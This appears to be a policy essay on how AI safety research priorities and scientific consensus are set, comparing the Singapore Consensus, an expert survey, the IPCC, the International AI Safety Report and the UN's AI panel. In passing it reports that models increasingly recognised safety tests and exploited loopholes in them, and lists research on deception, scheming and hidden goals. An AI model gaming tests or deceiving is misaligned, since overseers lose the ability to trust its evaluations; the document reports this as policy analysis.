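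Better forecasts wouldn't settle the argument, because adding up dollars ignores who suffers. A wrongful arrest may cost little money and still be a serious injustice, particularly if it keeps happening to the same group. Someone who gives extra weight to injustice could choose the project that addresses wrongful arrests even after accepting the more alarming forecast.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) would count any project that aims to reduce harms from AI as safety research and judge it on its merits. That seems fairer than excluding present harms by definition, but a broad label may hide real differences. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quotes Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, who found it absurd to use one term for both human extinction and the diversity of people in AI-generated pictures. A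 funder can address this by publishing how much it spends on reducing each kind of harm.

Lazar and Nelson (2023) make a different objection, which cuts across the two camps, in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a *Science* editorial written soon after Britain set up its AI taskforce. They argued that the dominant technical agenda was inadequate for both current and potential dangers. They wanted a sociotechnical approach, which studies an AI model together with the people, companies and institutions around it, because the harm often depends on all of them. For example, mediocre medical advice from a chatbot is more dangerous to someone without a good doctor, and testing the model alone would not reveal this.

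They are right that technical work isn't enough. But they also claim that only a sociotechnical approach can limit the dangers, which is hard to defend if it means technical problems can wait. You could know everything about a hospital and still not know whether the model it uses has a hidden goal. Britain's institute later did some of what they asked for. It funded research on how society could withstand AI's effects and studied people's emotional use of chatbots, although it put more money into alignment.

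### Do the two sides compete for the same money?

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes ethics and safety researchers as struggling over scarce attention and funding. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, mostly from the websites of research organisations and individual researchers, to see what the two groups study. They used software to group the papers by topic, then classified the risks and remedies in them by hand.

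The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and tangible harms, and the safety papers more with anticipating what capable systems might do, but concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance appeared in both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend cooperation on these problems, while acknowledging that other disagreements remain. They analysed only titles and abstracts, which can show what people work on but not whether a grant to one side left less money for the other.

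How much research on bias competes for money with research on other AI risks probably depends on the type of funding. Competition is direct when a single public budget covers both, as it did when British ministers steered their institute away from bias. It is weaker in philanthropy, because a donor who wants to prevent human extinction might spend the money on pandemics if they couldn't spend it on AI, and wouldn't necessarily give it to research on hiring software. Some funding is hard to classify. Open Philanthropy helped to pay for a safety programme at America's National Science Foundation, which may have brought new money into public research but also took up the time of an agency with many other demands on it.

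Junior researchers don't seem to be scarce. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and that it is nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Experienced supervisors are scarcer, and they change subjects to follow students and grants, as Saphra and Wiegreffe observed with interpretability. Policymakers' time may be the scarcest resource, and Ahmed argues that talk of AI-designed bioweapons drew official energy away from more ordinary regulation.

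Some research also serves both purposes. The 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends filtering harmful material out of training data, both to prevent child abuse images and to keep models from learning about biological weapons. Methods that stop people from removing the safeguards on an open model would also help with both problems. A funder who wanted to avoid the argument between the two camps could reasonably start with this kind of research.

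### How the Singapore Consensus was written

A common way to gather priorities is to convene many experts and ask them to agree on a text. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting on 26 April 2025 with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. They included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Chinese universities, as well as officials and members of nonprofits. They took part as individuals, not on behalf of their employers.

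An expert planning committee prepared a draft before the meeting. Its eight members were all academics, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Tsinghua University's Lan Xue. They drew on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence chaired by Bengio, and on existing research agendas, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Participants then commented in writing and in person over several rounds. The final text was meant to capture points of broad agreement.

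It divides technical research into three areas:

- **Risk assessment** covers ways to measure how severe and how likely a harm is, including tests, forecasts and secure facilities for outside evaluators.
- **Development** covers how to specify what a system should do, build it accordingly and verify the result.
- **Control** covers how to monitor a system after its release and intervene if something goes wrong.

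The text also identifies "areas of mutual interest", where rivals could share results without losing much. Boeing and Airbus, for instance, compete for customers but cooperate on safety information. This idea is a useful guide for international funding, though it is more helpful for finding research that is easy to share than research that would prevent the most harm.

The 2026 edition followed a meeting on 18 and 19 May with participants from 13 countries. All eight academics sat on a larger steering committee of 14, alongside the head of the industry's Frontier Model Forum and an official from the Singaporean authority that helped organise the meeting. The contributors added a fourth area, societal resilience, because incidents of misuse and malfunction had shown that prevention often fails. Their guide for policymakers lists mental health and child safety alongside cyberattacks, biological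 weapons and loss of control. People from very different institutions could therefore agree to include both present harms and catastrophic risks.

That kind of agreement is fairly easy to reach, because nobody has to give anything up when a topic is added. Neither edition divides a budget between the topics, so somebody with $10 million would still have to choose. Both editions also leave out policy research, even though a technical agenda can't do much to change developers' incentives. The 2026 contributors say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents if developers had had stronger reasons to use them.

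The process also shows little about what researchers in lower-income countries would put first. The 2026 contributors include an official from India's IT ministry and Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme, but most of the others work in Singapore, China, Britain or the United States. The text records only what people agreed on, so readers can't see which proposals were left out. One item, a call for safety tests in many languages, has obvious value to poorer countries, and the international network of institutes has begun to address it by including Kiswahili in its joint exercises.

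A country that imports its AI has little influence over how companies train it. Its researchers might therefore care more about local testing and incident response than about new training methods. But this is a guess, and funders should ask the researchers instead of relying on it.

### Ranking by survey

O'Brien and colleagues tried to produce a ranking in their survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They divided technical research into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew about. Only 53 (about 10%) did so, between December 2024 and March 2025.

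Respondents rated each area from 1 to 5 on two statements. For importance, they said how far they agreed that solving the area's main problems, and using the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or over $10 billion in economic damage. For tractability, they said whether an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues then averaged the ratings and multiplied the two averages to get a score out of 25. These areas came top:

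| Research area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
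| Testing hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The survey rated the three areas below very differently for tractability, and their ranking changes completely depending on whether a funder takes tractability into account.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product | Rank by importance | Rank by product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.5 | 1 | 2 |
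| Controlling access to models and securing their interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.1 | 2 | 3 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 | 3 | 1 |

Importance here means the benefit if the research succeeds. A funder who considered importance alone would spend heavily on problems where $10 million might make little difference. Multiplying importance by tractability corrects for this, but only for a funder with about $10 million to spend. For security work such as protecting supply chains, which respondents considered vital but too hard to advance with a small grant, O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years.

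The survey's scoring leaves out neglectedness, the third of the 80,000 Hours criteria. Companies have a strong commercial reason to monitor AI agents, because customers won't adopt agents they can't rely on. If companies will pay for most of that work anyway, an outside donor might do better to fund the research on how models reason.

The exact ranking is not very reliable. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, its score would have dropped to 19.8 and it would have come third. The general preference for testing and monitoring over theory is more believable, since it appears across many areas. Some lower-ranked results are also more reliable than the top one. For example, sixteen people rated research on detecting hidden abilities, which came sixth with a score of 18.59.

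The choice of respondents may have affected the results too. O'Brien and colleagues mainly recruited people who had written papers on the research areas, then asked them to rate the areas they knew best. All but one of the 53 found at least one area both important and tractable, which isn't surprising when specialists are judging their own fields. Among those who described their backgrounds, about half were academics and only one worked mainly for a government.

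The survey's designers also decided which harms mattered before anyone filled it in. They set a threshold of 100 deaths or $10 billion and left out sociotechnical research, which made it very unlikely that work on wrongful arrests would reach the top of the ranking. Their reason was sensible, since respondents need a common definition, and they explained it openly. But a funder who used the ranking would adopt the designers' view of harm along with the experts' view of what is tractable.

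### Dividing up the decision

One option is to divide the decisions among different groups. Which harms matter most is largely a question of values, which people can answer without training in machine learning. Every few years, a government could ask a public panel how to divide a budget among a handful of harms, such as abuse, job loss, cyberattacks and loss of control. That would cost far less than asking the public about 105 research areas. The panel would still rely on experts to judge how likely each harm is, so it should hear from some who disagree with each other.

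Specialists could then choose the projects within each share. Developers should tell the specialists what is going wrong inside their companies, but shouldn't have a vote on research that might embarrass the companies. Publishing the rejected projects as well as the chosen ones would let outsiders see whether the specialists were just funding their own subjects.

It would be a mistake to allocate all the money through an official list of agreed priorities, because that process would probably have rejected alignment research in the early 2010s, when most academics did. Private donors don't need anyone's agreement, so they can fund unpopular questions that the list leaves out, but they waste that freedom if they all fund the same ones.

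## What scientific consensus on AI risk would mean

A public panel dividing a research budget among harms would have to ask experts how likely each harm was, and the experts would disagree. Governments often respond to such disagreement by asking scientists for a consensus. But "consensus" has at least four meanings, and a claim that is true in one sense can be badly misleading in another.

### Four kinds of agreement

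Consensus can mean:

- unanimity, where every expert believes a claim
- a large majority, where most experts believe it and a few don't
- agreement on the evidence but not its meaning, where experts accept the same results and draw different conclusions
- a text nobody blocks, where everyone lets the wording stand, whether or not they believe it

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose five experts put the chance that AI will cause a particular disaster at 0.5%, 2%, 10%, 20% and 50%. A committee drafting their joint statement could choose from these sentences:

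| Sentence | Experts who believe it |
|---|---|
| "The risk is at least 0.5%" | 5 of 5 |
| "The risk is at least 2%" | 4 of 5 |
| "The risk is at least 10%" | 3 of 5 |
| "The risk is at least 20%" | 2 of 5 |
| "The risk is at least 50%" | 1 of 5 |

The five experts agree only on the weakest sentence. A minister who read it would probably assume the experts thought the risk was small, although three of them put it at 10% or more. The mean of their estimates, 16.5%, wouldn't help much, because none of them believes it. Only publishing the full range, 0.5% to 50%, would show the minister that the experts differ by a factor of 100.

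The five could still agree on the evidence. They might all accept the result of a test in which a model broke into a simulated company network, but disagree about whether the model could break into a real network with people defending it. More tests might not resolve the disagreement. Hulme, in *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, cites an experiment in which groups of similarly qualified experts reached quite different conclusions from the same data.

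A text that passes because nobody blocks it can hide even more disagreement. The expert who puts the risk at 2% might not object to "at least 10%" because she wants support for a different sentence, or because it is late. All five experts' names would then appear under a claim that only three of them believe.

Sincere agreement can also be wrong. Hulme sets out three conditions, from the philosopher Boaz Miller, for treating a consensus as a sign of knowledge: the experts should share standards of evidence, different lines of evidence should point the same way, and the experts should come from varied backgrounds. Research on AI risk falls short on at least two of these. Evaluators have no agreed standard for judging tests of hacking ability, and many researchers who study loss of control share funders, offices and friends. A unanimous panel on loss of control would therefore be weaker evidence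 than one on the causes of global warming.

### How the climate panel works

The usual model for an AI panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. Volunteer scientists review existing research for the panel, which does none of its own, and governments approve a summary. For one recent assessment, 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers, according to Ho and colleagues.

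Governments agree on a report's outline before anyone writes it, and they nominate many of the possible authors. An elected bureau then picks the authors, aiming for a mixture of disciplines, opinions and regions. This process improves accuracy if it brings in expertise that a smaller group would lack, and it makes the report harder for a government to dismiss as foreign propaganda. But agreeing on the outline also gives governments an early chance to keep subjects out. De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, reports that oil-producing countries opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" in outlines because they wanted to divert attention from the main causes of climate change.

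The drafts go through two main rounds of review. Experts normally get eight weeks to comment on the first draft, then governments and experts get at least eight weeks to comment on the second (IPCC 2013). Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who help keep it balanced and complete. The panel publishes the comments and the authors' replies once the report is final. These reviews probably improve accuracy more than any other step, because many people who know the subject but didn't write the draft read it. The authors also learn from the government comments which sentences will be disputed. De Pryck notes that this can lead authors to censor themselves.

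IPCC authors have to use fixed terms to say how sure they are. They rate their confidence in a finding on a five-step scale from very low to very high, depending on the evidence and on how far scientists agree, as ConservationBytes' *Even the IPCC undersells the climate emergency* (2019) explains. When they can put a number on the uncertainty, they choose from seven likelihood terms, the highest of which, "virtually certain", means 99–100%. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) advises authors to consider early on where they may need to describe a range of views. The fixed terms let readers distinguish a well-supported finding from an informed guess. They also take little extra time to use, so an AI panel could adopt them without copying anything else from the IPCC.

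The most unusual step is line-by-line approval, which applies to the Summary for Policymakers, the short version written for officials. Governments "accept" the full report without discussing every sentence. Delegates usually spend a week going through the summary with its authors, and a sentence passes when nobody else asks to speak. If a few delegates object to a sentence, they may settle it with the authors in an informal huddle. If many object, they form a contact group, which can meet for days under two government chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The authors check that any new wording fits the full report, and the panel would face severe criticism if it changed a statement without their consent.

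The summary is therefore a text that no delegate blocks, although the authors' role prevents delegates from writing whatever they like. When delegates can't agree on wording, they can delete the sentence or record the disagreement in a footnote or the meeting's minutes. The philosopher John Broome, who helped write a 2014 report, recalled that delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice, but became more cooperative when the authors threatened to resign.

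De Pryck considers government approval one of the main reasons the IPCC has high standing with policymakers. A government that has agreed to every line of a summary can't easily dispute the science in later negotiations, but it can still try. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, then said this did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At that year's UN climate conference, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision to "welcome" the report.

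Most of the delegates' comments make the summary clearer, according to De Pryck, so approval can improve the writing as well as the politics. It probably does little to make the underlying science more accurate, because the authors finish the full report before approval begins. The week of approval comes at the end of a cycle that typically takes five to seven years, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024).

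### Two proposals for AI

Ho and colleagues describe an IPCC-like body for AI, the "Commission on Frontier AI", in the same paper as their AI Safety Project. It would assess the opportunities of advanced AI as well as the risks, including how AI could help poorer countries and whether regulation slows innovation. The argument for it has three premises:

1. Some AI risks may require governments to act together before any harm occurs.
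2. Governments are less likely to do so while experts disagree about the dangers.
3. An internationally representative group of experts could reach a shared view.

To support the second premise, Pouget and colleagues say that shared scientific understanding was a necessary precondition for past progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation. It may not be necessary for progress on AI, since governments signed the Bletchley declaration and founded AI safety institutes while experts were still divided. But those commitments required fairly little of governments, and an agreement to limit what companies can build would need much firmer support.

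Ho and colleagues, who propose the commission, themselves doubt the third premise. They point out that there is relatively little research on the risks of advanced AI for a commission to assess. There is also no established discipline like climate science that could resist political pressure if governments nominated the experts. The commission could encourage research by holding conferences, publishing research agendas and writing a common framework of concepts. Even so, Ho and colleagues conclude that it might not build consensus effectively, particularly if it aimed for broad political representation. They also conclude that less formal advisory panels might keep up better with the technology.

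Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposes that scientists use their own conference to form a consensus. NeurIPS is a leading annual meeting of AI researchers, and over 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. Bommasani distinguishes between producing evidence, summarising it and forming a consensus. He argues that the International AI Safety Report already summarises the evidence well, but that nobody has an established process for forming a consensus.

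Bommasani proposes three cheap pilots:

- A standing working group of leading researchers and AI policy specialists would hold discussions throughout the year and present its conclusions at a special session of the conference.
- A special track or theme, initially for one year, would invite papers that survey scientists' views, analyse conflicting evidence or develop ways to reach agreement.
- A debate in the main programme would tackle a question on which researchers disagree, and surveys before and after the conference would measure opinion in the field.

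The surveys look the most useful, because they would show the spread of opinion that a joint text tends to hide. Researchers in natural language processing ran a similar survey of their field in 2022, with questions on industry influence and AGI. Some people might change their answers after a debate because one side had the better speaker, so the second survey should also include a question about what changed their minds.

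The paper suggests starting with technical questions that hold up policymaking, such as which tests of AI models are good enough for a law to rely on and how a law should decide which models to cover. Some rules use the amount of computing used to train a model, but researchers disagree about whether this is a good guide to its danger. These questions are a sensible place to start because people can make progress on them without first agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe.

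Bommasani expects some researchers to object that policy is none of NeurIPS's business, and replies that the conference already accepts papers on AI policy and that peer review already helps to form scientific opinion. Others may object that the field is too divided. Bommasani answers that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently, and that people who disagree about which risks matter most can still agree that they need better measurements.

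The conference's ties to industry are a more serious problem. NeurIPS depends heavily on AI companies for funding, and many of their employees attend. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage these ties much as it manages conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. But a biased consensus about which models to regulate could be worth billions to a company, far more than a biased review of one paper. At the least, the surveys should report the answers of industry and academic researchers separately.

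### Where the climate comparison breaks down

Evidence about AI goes out of date much faster than evidence about the climate. The IPCC's two review rounds normally take a total of 16 weeks. At the pace of early 2026, the length of the hacking tasks that leading models can finish would grow by about 70% in that time. A report on what models can do would be out of date by the time governments had approved it, although a cycle of several years might suit questions whose answers change more slowly, such as how poorer countries can benefit from AI.

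Much of the best AI research also comes out without peer review, partly because peer review is slow. This difference is smaller than it looks, because the IPCC lets authors use unpublished material if they justify it and make it available to reviewers. An AI panel could follow the same rule and use it more often. According to Bommasani, the International AI Safety Report judges sources by their originality, their impact and how openly they describe their methods and limitations. An original and influential result can still be wrong, so the report's accuracy depends heavily on who judges the sources.

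Company secrecy is harder to deal with. Traditional scientific assessments rely on published papers and data from member states, but AI companies hold much of the latest information on what their models can do and how people use them. Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries, possibly AI safety institutes, could collect this data and anonymise it before publication. A panel would still see only what the companies handed over, but it could give a finding a lower confidence rating when it had not seen the relevant data, and say why.

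AI risk differs most from climate change in that some of its central questions concern systems nobody has built. Climate scientists also predict conditions nobody has observed, but the physics of warming stays the same. The next AI model may work differently from the last one, and its dangers will depend partly on decisions its developer hasn't made yet. Experts could agree completely about today's models and still have no shared basis for judging whether people will lose control of later ones. A panel could therefore report what its members agree on about existing systems and publish their individual estimates about future ones.

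### Too calm or too alarming

Some critics of the IPCC argue that the search for agreement makes a panel underplay unlikely but severe outcomes. The best-known case is the 2007 assessment's projection of sea-level rise. The climate scientist James Hansen called it troublingly conservative because the need for consensus had led the panel to discount new and uncertain research on how ice sheets move. According to Hulme, Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that governments now needed a full exploration of the uncertainty more than a consensus. The problem could be worse for AI because, as Bommasani acknowledges, AI experts disagree most about the extreme risks, and a consensus report could easily cover fraud in detail but remain vague about extinction.

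Defenders of consensus can reply that a panel can still report disagreement. Under the IPCC's rules, authors should describe differing views that have significant scientific support, and the panel's procedures allow formal minority reports, though people rarely use them. A consensus can also be a range. IPCC scientists long agreed that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. That estimate, though wide, anchored the scientific side of the policy debate.

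The opposite complaint is that a panel set up to study risk will exaggerate it. In 2024, Ireland's representative on the expert panel for the International AI Safety Report recorded a concern that the interim version was "excessively negative". The people most worried about AI may be the most eager to serve on such a panel, and readers may mistake a long list of possible harms for a prediction.

A risk report exaggerates if it makes harms sound more likely or more severe than the evidence suggests. Leaving out the benefits is not in itself exaggeration, any more than it is in a leaflet about a drug's side effects. A panel can guard against exaggeration by including sceptics among its authors, stating likelihoods wherever it can, and publishing dissents, as the interim report did with Ireland's. A government deciding whether to restrict a technology also needs to know its benefits, but it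 can learn about those from another report.

Both complaints could be true of the same report. In the example of the five experts, "at least 0.5%" sounds too calm and "as high as 50%" sounds too alarming. Printing all five estimates would avoid both problems, but a minister would then have five numbers to act on instead of one.

Curry (2013), a climate scientist, makes a more basic objection. She argues that explicitly seeking consensus introduces bias into science, and that decisions under deep uncertainty don't require consensus. In the example of the five experts, she is right about some decisions but not others. Suppose the disaster would cost $100 billion and a safeguard would prevent it entirely. At a risk of 0.5% the expected loss is $500 million, so all five would support a safeguard costing $300 million. If the safeguard cost $5 billion, the three with the highest estimates would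 support it and the other two would not.

Governments can therefore take precautions that require little sacrifice without waiting for the experts to agree on a probability. They can't avoid the disagreement when a precaution requires a large sacrifice, such as a long pause in training new models. They could ask the experts to vote, and Hulme notes that courts and parliaments keep their authority without unanimous decisions. But a three-to-two vote for a pause wouldn't show whether the majority was right.

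### Two reports instead of one

Pouget and colleagues drew on a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Oxford's Martin School held in July 2024. They concluded that no single body could be fast, scientifically rigorous and politically inclusive all at once, and made three recommendations:

1. The UN should run a process like the IPCC's, with governments deeply involved. It would take several years per cycle and cover a broad range of issues, including the benefits of AI.
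2. A separate body should report at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI alone. Independent academics would control the text, and the project would have a permanent home and long-term funding.
3. The two bodies should coordinate, for example through a formal agreement or shared advisers, but neither should have to wait for the other.

The division deals with a political problem. Many countries worry more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it, so they may ignore a report that covers only the dangers. But if a single report covered everything, governments more concerned about risk might complain that it had weakened the warnings.

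The plan's weakness is that governments could more easily ignore the faster report, having had little part in it. Pouget and colleagues respond by citing the Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on the economics of climate change, which influenced the UN's work without any formal link to it. The review shows that an outside report can succeed, but it is only one example and was unusually influential.

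They also compared three possible hosts for the annual report:

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Resistance to political disputes | Global inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council, which links scientific bodies | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

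Pouget and colleagues call these ratings initial indications. The institutes' "strong" rating now looks too generous, given Britain's September 2026 dispute with the White House over access to models. The International Science Council would be further from such disputes, but it often raises money project by project, which is a poor basis for a report that must appear every year.

Governments have since adopted the basic idea of two separate processes. The UN agreed to a scientific panel on AI in its Global Digital Compact of 2024 and created it by resolution in August 2025, according to The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025). Drafts of the compact already included the panel when Pouget and colleagues wrote, so they deserve little credit for it. The International AI Safety Report remained outside the UN. Its first full edition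 came out in January 2025 with contributions from 33 countries, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025).

The UN panel fulfils only part of the first recommendation, because Pouget and colleagues wanted scientists and governments to write its reports together. They warned that a purely scientific UN panel might say less about the gravest risks and still lack the political support that government involvement can bring.

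## How the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel reach their findings

Governments approve every line of the climate panel's summaries, but they have no such power over the International AI Safety Report or the reports of the UN's scientific panel on AI. The experts can therefore work faster and write more bluntly. When the Safety Report's experts disagree, the chair decides what goes into the text. The resolution that created the UN panel doesn't set out a way for its forty members to settle a dispute.

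### The chair's final say

The governments at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 wanted a shared account of the evidence on advanced AI. Britain commissioned one, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a set of rules from that February, lays down the procedure:

1. The chair decides what the report will cover, and appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers.
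2. The writers review existing research. They can use high-quality work that hasn't been through peer review, and they have to explain where experts disagree and why.
3. An expert advisory panel, whose members governments nominate, meets at least twice to comment on drafts.
4. A secretariat collects the comments, coordinates the edits and advises the chair on making the text suitable for policymakers.
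5. The chair and secretariat look for wording that the advisory panel can agree on. If they can't find any, the chair decides.
6. Members of the advisory panel see a near-final version and can have any remaining disagreement noted in a footnote or an appendix.

The writers can't recommend policies. They can report that a safeguard often fails, for example, but not that governments should require a better one.

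Under these rules, a government can't delete a sentence it dislikes. At most, it can have its nominee's objection printed, as happened in 2024 when Ireland's nominee complained about the tone of the interim version. This is probably better for readers than losing the sentence, as can happen at the climate panel, because they can see both the finding and the objection.

However, the rules give this right only to the government nominees. A writer who thinks the chair has got something wrong can argue with him but can't insist on a footnote. That is an odd choice for a scientific assessment, because the writers will often know the research better than the nominees. In July 2025 the nominees ranged from AI professors to civil servants, according to the list of members in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. Japan had chosen Sony's chief technology officer, and the United States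 a Commerce Department lawyer. An official may be able to judge whether ministers will understand a draft, but is less likely than the writers to spot a flaw in a test for deception.

The 2024 rules formally covered only the first report, and the British government planned to review them before any further reports. In the second full edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a similar process. More than 30 people wrote the text. Outside specialists read the early drafts. The advisory panel, the senior advisers, civil-society groups and 18 companies then commented on a combined draft.

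The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Developers can correct mistakes about their own models that nobody else would notice, but they also have a reason to ask for gentler wording. The climate panel publishes its reviewers' comments. The 2024 rules don't require the team to do this, so readers have no guaranteed way to find out what changes a developer asked for.

### Five publications and a missing country

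The interim version, the *International Scientific Report* (2024), came out in May 2024 with contributions from 75 experts. The first full edition followed in January 2025, slightly later than planned under the rules. That autumn the team published two shorter "key updates", one in October on capabilities and one in November on safeguards. The second full edition, published in February 2026, involved over 100 experts.

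The updates were a good idea, because a yearly report goes out of date quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The UN panel has since cited a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete. At that rate, the half-hour limit would have risen to between 80 minutes and nearly three hours by December.

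The second edition covers less ground than the first. It deals with "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. The team dropped bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work, but kept AI's effects on jobs and people's autonomy.

Bengio and colleagues found that safety testing had become less reliable, since models increasingly recognised tests and exploited loopholes in them. Several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice make biological weapons. Twelve companies had published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, but most of these efforts were voluntary. Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that progress would slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030. They also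 used forecasts and scenarios from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which give policymakers a better idea of the possible outcomes than a single agreed prediction would.

The United States left the advisory panel between the two editions. The July 2025 list of the panel had places for 30 countries, as well as the European Union, the OECD and the UN. The February 2026 list has 29 countries. The second edition's claim that its advisers come from "over 30 countries and international organisations" is true only because the total includes the three organisations.

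Neither list includes a reason. The United States objected to the UN panel in the same month, but that is a separate body. The scientific loss is probably small, since researchers at American universities still helped to write the report and American companies reviewed it. The political loss matters more because most of the leading developers are American, and their government no longer has a nominee who can comment on drafts and whom it might later have to contradict.

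### How the UN chose forty experts

The idea of a UN panel came from a group of advisers that Secretary-General António Guterres set up in 2023, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (Resolution 79/325) created the panel in August 2025. Its forty members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they don't represent their governments or employers. Each year they must produce a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report that reviews existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. They can also issue thematic briefs when they think one is necessary.

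Governments could nominate people, but the resolution also required an open call for candidates. Guterres then had to recommend forty names, with no more than two from the same country or employer and none from the UN's staff. *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (Shein, 2026) reports that more than 2,600 candidates from 140 countries competed for the places. China, Germany and the United States have two members each. The panel's elected co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

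The General Assembly made the final decision, appointing all forty on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the UN's account of the meeting. The United States, which had asked for the vote, and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

The American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the yearly meeting where the panel presents its report, a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to regulate technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition. This is a weak objection to the panel itself, which can't regulate anything and isn't supposed to recommend policies. It makes more sense as a worry that governments could later cite the panel's findings when they negotiate rules.

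Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member. Ukraine's representative said the member had close links to Russian institutions, including a role in managing a leading state-owned bank. The assembly was voting on the whole list, so Ukraine couldn't reject one name without opposing the other 39.

Ukraine's complaint exposed a gap in the rules. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so after their appointment. But the resolution doesn't specify who assesses these disclosures, whether the public can see them, or which interests would disqualify somebody. The UN's general regulations for its experts also require members to promise not to take instructions from any government.

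The resolution gives just as little detail on working methods. Governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. At the climate panel and its counterpart for biodiversity, an assembly of all the member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest and on preparing reports. The AI panel has no such assembly, so its members have more freedom, but nobody outside could know in advance how they would use it. At the February meeting, Britain's representative urged them to agree on and publish their methods for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

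*UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a different design to the negotiators, with a council of 40 member states alongside a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts, and four working groups. A council might have given governments more of a stake in the findings. But it would also have let them argue about the wording there, and the first report would almost certainly have taken longer.

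### A global assessment in three months

The members met for the first time in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. They met in person once, for three days, and held over 60 meetings online. Staff from the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing, and answered to the panel on content.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. For instance, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Meanwhile, developers were still designing most of the safety tests for their own models.

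The panel gave at least as much attention to who benefits from AI. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. AI serves most of the world's 7,000 languages poorly or not at all. In one case involving Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". In India, an AI system had helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. It saved patients' sight because clinics could already provide follow-up treatment.

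The panel also said it couldn't answer with confidence whether productivity gains on individual tasks would add up to gains for a whole economy, or how much AI increases the risk that somebody will deliberately start a pandemic.

The panel's report shows signs of haste. In the summary, the panel wrote that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the main text, the figure is roughly 60%, the starting year is 1940, and the finding applies only to the United States. The mistake doesn't affect any major conclusion, but it is in the part ministers are most likely to read.

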